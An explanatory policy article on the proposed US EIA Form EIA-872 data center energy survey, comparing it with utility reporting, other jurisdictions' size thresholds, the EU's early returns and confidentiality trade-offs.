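On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a yearly Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872). Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027 with data for the previous year. It is taking public comments until January 26, 2027.

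The proposed definition covers a separate building, or a clearly marked-off area inside one, that exists to house servers, storage and network equipment, along with supporting systems such as backup batteries and cooling. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling networks also counts as a reporting facility. These details come from 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of an article on the legal site JD Supra.

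EIA's rule would introduce a new way to decide where one data center ends, based on shared power and cooling. Cleanview counts buildings, and Epoch AI groups nearby buildings with the same owner or operator. An advantage of EIA's rule is that selling a building wouldn't change the count as long as the pipes and cables stayed in place. But buildings can share a substation and still have separate cooling, as may well happen on campuses of standard cloud buildings. EIA will need to specify in the form's instructions whether those buildings file together or separately. The choice affects the number of facilities but not their total electricity use, provided that nobody reports both the campus and its buildings.

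The 1 MW threshold should exclude little of the country's data center electricity use. A server room would need about 220 racks at 4.5 kW each to reach it, so nearly all office closets and most hospital server rooms fall below it. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report attributed only about 10% of server electricity in 2023 to organizations' internal data centers of every size, and some of those exceed 1 MW. The threshold would also exclude small colocation sites, but the survey should still cover most data center electricity use if everyone responds. Missing a single 1 GW campus would leave as large a gap as missing a thousand sites at the threshold.

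The expected 1,400 responses fall between Cleanview's counts of 662 operating campuses and 1,571 operating buildings. This suggests that EIA has a list of roughly the right length to start from, but it doesn't confirm either count, because Cleanview and EIA use different size limits and rules for campuses.

The notice estimates the total reporting cost at $1,158,268, or about $830 and 8.7 hours per response. That is trivial even for the owner of a 1 MW site, so the paperwork is a weak argument against the survey.

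Voltgrid News found that the notice doesn't specify whether companies must respond, even though EIA plans a mandatory survey. The notice also doesn't list the questions, and describes the subject only as energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics. If the form leaves out AI chips, it could make the national electricity total much more accurate without showing how much of that electricity AI uses.

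An annual survey will also lag behind the fastest-growing sites. Epoch estimates that the IT capacity of Colossus 2 grew about fivefold between October 2025 and late November 2026. A figure for its 2026 electricity use would average over most of that growth and would not appear until at least 2027.

### Asking utilities instead

Another way to collect the data is to ask the companies that sell the electricity. Congress chose this route in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to 商傳媒, the act requires EIA to add computing sites to its existing Form EIA-861. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill by 62 to 33 on November 19 and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026)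 confirms that the president signed it into law on December 3.

Form EIA-861 is one of the surveys that EIA sends to companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). These companies already read the meters, so one utility could report on hundreds of data centers without help from their owners. At present, outsiders who want to know data centers' share of a utility's sales have to rely on figures like Dominion's 28% in Virginia. The revised form could provide that share for every utility.

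However, utilities can't measure the electricity that a campus generates for itself, because it never passes through their meters. Colossus 2 has its own gas turbines, and Oracle plans to run Stargate Jupiter on fuel cells. Utilities also can't isolate the electricity used by a hospital's server room, because the hospital's meter combines it with the wards' use. EIA could fill both gaps by surveying operators directly with Form EIA-872, and it could check the two forms against each other where they overlap.

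The two surveys may not cover the same facilities, though. EconoTimes reports that the act's rules on who pays for the grid apply to Bitcoin mining as well as AI and other computing. If EIA uses the same scope for Form EIA-861, the total will include Bitcoin mines, which Smith and colleagues leave out. Summaries of the EIA-872 proposal don't mention mines. If only one survey includes them, the official totals could differ by several percent.

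### Why the thresholds differ

Laws and grid rules draw the line at very different sizes.

| Rule | Threshold | What it measures | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023 | 300 kW | Electrical connection, without redundant capacity | Saving energy and reusing waste heat |
| EU reporting rule | 500 kW | Installed IT power | Comparing energy performance |
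| Proposed Form EIA-872 | 1 MW | IT design capacity | National energy statistics |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025 | 1 MW, or 10 MW for enterprise sites | IT load | Keeping essential services secure |
| PJM large-load registry | 50 MW | A customer's load | Managing power shortages |
| Proposed NERC standards | 50 MW, supplied at 100 kV or more | Computing load | Keeping the grid stable |
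| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Load at one site | Screening grid requests and planning cuts |
| US permitting order, July 2025 | Over 100 MW | New load dedicated to AI | Faster federal permits |
| MISO fast-track proposal | Over 200 MW | Any large load, with new generation nearby | Faster grid studies |

The highest threshold is more than 600 times the lowest, but most of the thresholds make sense for their purpose. A law meant to save energy has to cover small sites, because they tend to waste the largest share of their electricity. The 2007 American definition has no minimum size for a similar reason.

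The British bill is about what happens when a data center fails. Its threshold is ten times higher for enterprise sites than for others, presumably because a failure at a colocation building can cut off many organizations at once, while a failure at a company's own site mostly affects that company and its customers.

Grid operators care about large customers because cutting off one 50 MW site relieves the grid as much as cutting off fifty 1 MW sites, and they have to contact only one site. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reported that large users could have their power cut during shortages under a plan from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has since approved the rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to the registry, according to 商傳媒.

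NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, is instead concerned about large loads that transfer away from the grid, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). When a fault disturbs the voltage, a data center may switch to its batteries and generators within moments, and the grid suddenly has more power than customers are using. The 50 MW threshold fits this problem imperfectly, because ten 25 MW buildings on the same line could all switch at once and remove 250 MW of demand, though none of them reaches the threshold alone.

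Two of the grid rules offer faster review to larger projects. The permitting order speeds up federal approvals for sites with more than 100 MW of new AI load. The Midwestern grid operator MISO has proposed a 120-day study for loads above 200 MW that come with new generation in the same zone (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). Developers near these thresholds have a reason to request more power than they need, whereas a reporting threshold gives them a reason to stay just below it or split a site in two.

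Only the permitting order's definition depends on AI use. A 150 MW cloud campus with 60 MW of AI servers would exceed the Texas threshold but not qualify under the order. A list of projects under the order would therefore be a poor inventory of data centers, because it would omit campuses like this one. Texas's list would include them, but it would be a poor guide to AI capacity because sites qualify regardless of AI use.

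Even thresholds that look close can apply to different quantities, so converting kilowatts to megawatts isn't enough to compare them. A site with 450 kW of IT capacity and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs a connection of about 630 kW. It would be a data center under the German act but too small for the EU reporting rule.

Some rules may not need a definition of a data center. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would ask state regulators to consider making large customers pay for the grid upgrades they require. Quartz (2026) reported that the bill originally applied to customers drawing at least 100 MW. A committee later replaced that general rule with a narrower one for data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Technology companies have argued that the law should treat them like other large users. They have a good case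 when it comes to paying for upgrades, since a substation costs the same whether it supplies 100 MW to servers or to a smelter. Their case is weaker for stability standards, because computers can drop off the grid or change their demand much faster than most machinery.

### The European Union's first returns

The EU already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year, under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that sets out the details. Operators must report floor area, installed IT power, total electricity use, the electricity used by IT equipment, water use and reused heat, among other things. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the second in May 2025.

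The European Commission estimates that only about a third of eligible data centers reported in the first round. That is higher than the 18% response rate in EIA's 2021 pilot, but low for a legal requirement. Operators had little time to prepare, and some governments were late in writing the directive into national law. Response rates should therefore improve.

Improving coverage will make the early data hard to use for measuring growth. If coverage rose from a third of sites to half, and the new respondents resembled the old ones, reported electricity use would rise by 50% without any construction. Following only the sites that report in every round would avoid this error but would leave out new data centers, where most of the growth is.

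The response rate is also uncertain because nobody has a complete list of the sites that should have reported, so the Commission had to estimate the number of eligible data centers. Official reporting therefore still depends on the kind of work that Data Center Map and Epoch AI do. A satellite image can show that a large campus exists even when no report has been filed for it, so regulators can ask the owner why.

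A third of the sites could also hold much more than a third of the capacity if the largest companies complied first. Rough estimates of each missing site's power, rather than just a count of those sites, could show whether this is the case.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have valid security and competitive reasons to keep some of this information private. Amazon withholds the exact addresses of its Northern Virginia buildings for security, and a public map of each site's substations and backup systems could help an attacker. An AI company that knew the number and type of chips a rival had installed could estimate how large a model the rival could train. A developer that revealed its next site too early could face higher land prices or a competing request to connect to the grid.

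These arguments justify withholding some facts more than others. A 1 GW campus is visible from space, and its air permits often list the generators. Epoch AI found Amazon's Mississippi site from a news report and satellite images, so keeping its address off a government list would not have hidden it for long. Annual electricity use is harder to determine from outside, but it reveals little about how a company trains its models. Chip counts are the most sensitive, but a count published two years late would be of little use to a competitor.

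Residents and other electricity customers may have to pay for the lines and power plants that data centers require. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge to supply or pay for the generation they need. In a letter to EIA, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley argue that compulsory reporting is necessary to see whether the companies keep that promise. They ask for annual, peak and hourly electricity use, along with the prices that companies pay.

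Form EIA-872 is unlikely to let the senators hold individual companies to account, and they would need a separate disclosure rule for that. EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law and publish only aggregates. The law restricts such data to statistical purposes, so a regulator couldn't use one company's answers to enforce that company's pledge. This protection should make companies more willing to answer honestly, and it suits a survey that aims for a national total.

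Confidentiality also limits the local statistics that EIA can publish. Amazon's New Carlisle campus probably uses much of Indiana's data center electricity. If EIA published a state total, a competitor could subtract estimates for the smaller sites and come close to Amazon's consumption. Statistical agencies normally withhold a total when one respondent dominates it. The states and counties with the largest campuses could therefore have no published figure, even though their residents have the most reason to want one.

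The EU's regulation similarly keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential and publishes totals for countries and for the EU as a whole. Researchers can compare these totals with national models like Berkeley Lab's, but can't use them to check an estimate for one campus. Releasing a sample of site-level figures after a delay, or sharing it with approved researchers under a confidentiality agreement, would allow such checks at much less risk to the companies.

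### The fields that would reconcile the measures

A short form could resolve most of the disagreements between rival measures, as long as it kept different quantities in separate fields.

| Field | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each building and for its campus | Whether two sources are counting the same site |
| IT capacity and facility capacity, both on a stated date | Which kind of megawatt a figure describes |
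| Yearly electricity use, for the whole site and for IT equipment, including power generated there | PUE, average load and national electricity use |
| AI accelerators in operation, by model | AI's presence at a site and its peak computing power |
| Project stage, with the date of each change | Which planned capacity has opened, shrunk or disappeared |

Suppose a campus reports two buildings with a combined IT capacity of 100 MW and facility capacity of 120 MW. Over a year it uses 700,000 MWh, of which 610,000 MWh goes to IT equipment, and it runs 49,000 Nvidia B300 chips. Cleanview could count the buildings as two data centers and Epoch AI could count the campus as one, and a reader could see why the counts differ. The annual PUE is 700,000 ÷ 610,000 = 1.15. The average draw is 700,000 ÷ 8,760 = 80 MW, or 67% of facility capacity. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for Stargate Abilene, the chips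 provide about 124,000 H100 equivalents. Researchers would no longer have to guess the load, the cooling overhead or the chip model.

The same identifier would help analysts track spending. If records of Oracle's spending, OpenAI's rent and a lender's loan all listed one campus identifier, an analyst could see that they paid for the same equipment. Asking for costs on an energy form would be less useful, because landlords and tenants each know only their own part of the total.

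To get reliable chip counts for colocation buildings, a government would have to ask the tenants, perhaps only those using more than 1 MW. It would also have to give them the landlord's site number to put on the form.

*Information is Power* (2026), by ARI, an American advocacy group that favors more disclosure, proposes separating the energy used by IT equipment, cooling and power delivery, and also separating training from inference. The first split is practical because operators can meter each system separately. The second would be valuable for forecasting but much harder to report, because the same GPUs can do both. Surveying a few large operators would probably produce better data on training and inference than asking all 1,400 respondents.

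Project stage should be reported on a different form, because EIA-872 covers the energy use of existing data centers. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy took the rare step of urging FERC, in a filing, to support continuous tracking of whether projects enter service, shrink, are delayed or get canceled, so that the customers who create the need for new power plants can be made to pay for them. Researchers could use the same records to calculate what share of announced capacity opens, which is the largest uncertainty in estimating computing power from announcements.

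PJM would have to get those records from utilities because it has no queue of its own for large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). In September 2026, 12 utilities presented their expected large loads to PJM, which now reviews them under updated guidelines on how likely each project is to go ahead. If each project kept the same identification number with every utility, and its operator later used that number on Form EIA-872, researchers could follow a data center from its first request for power to the electricity it uses.
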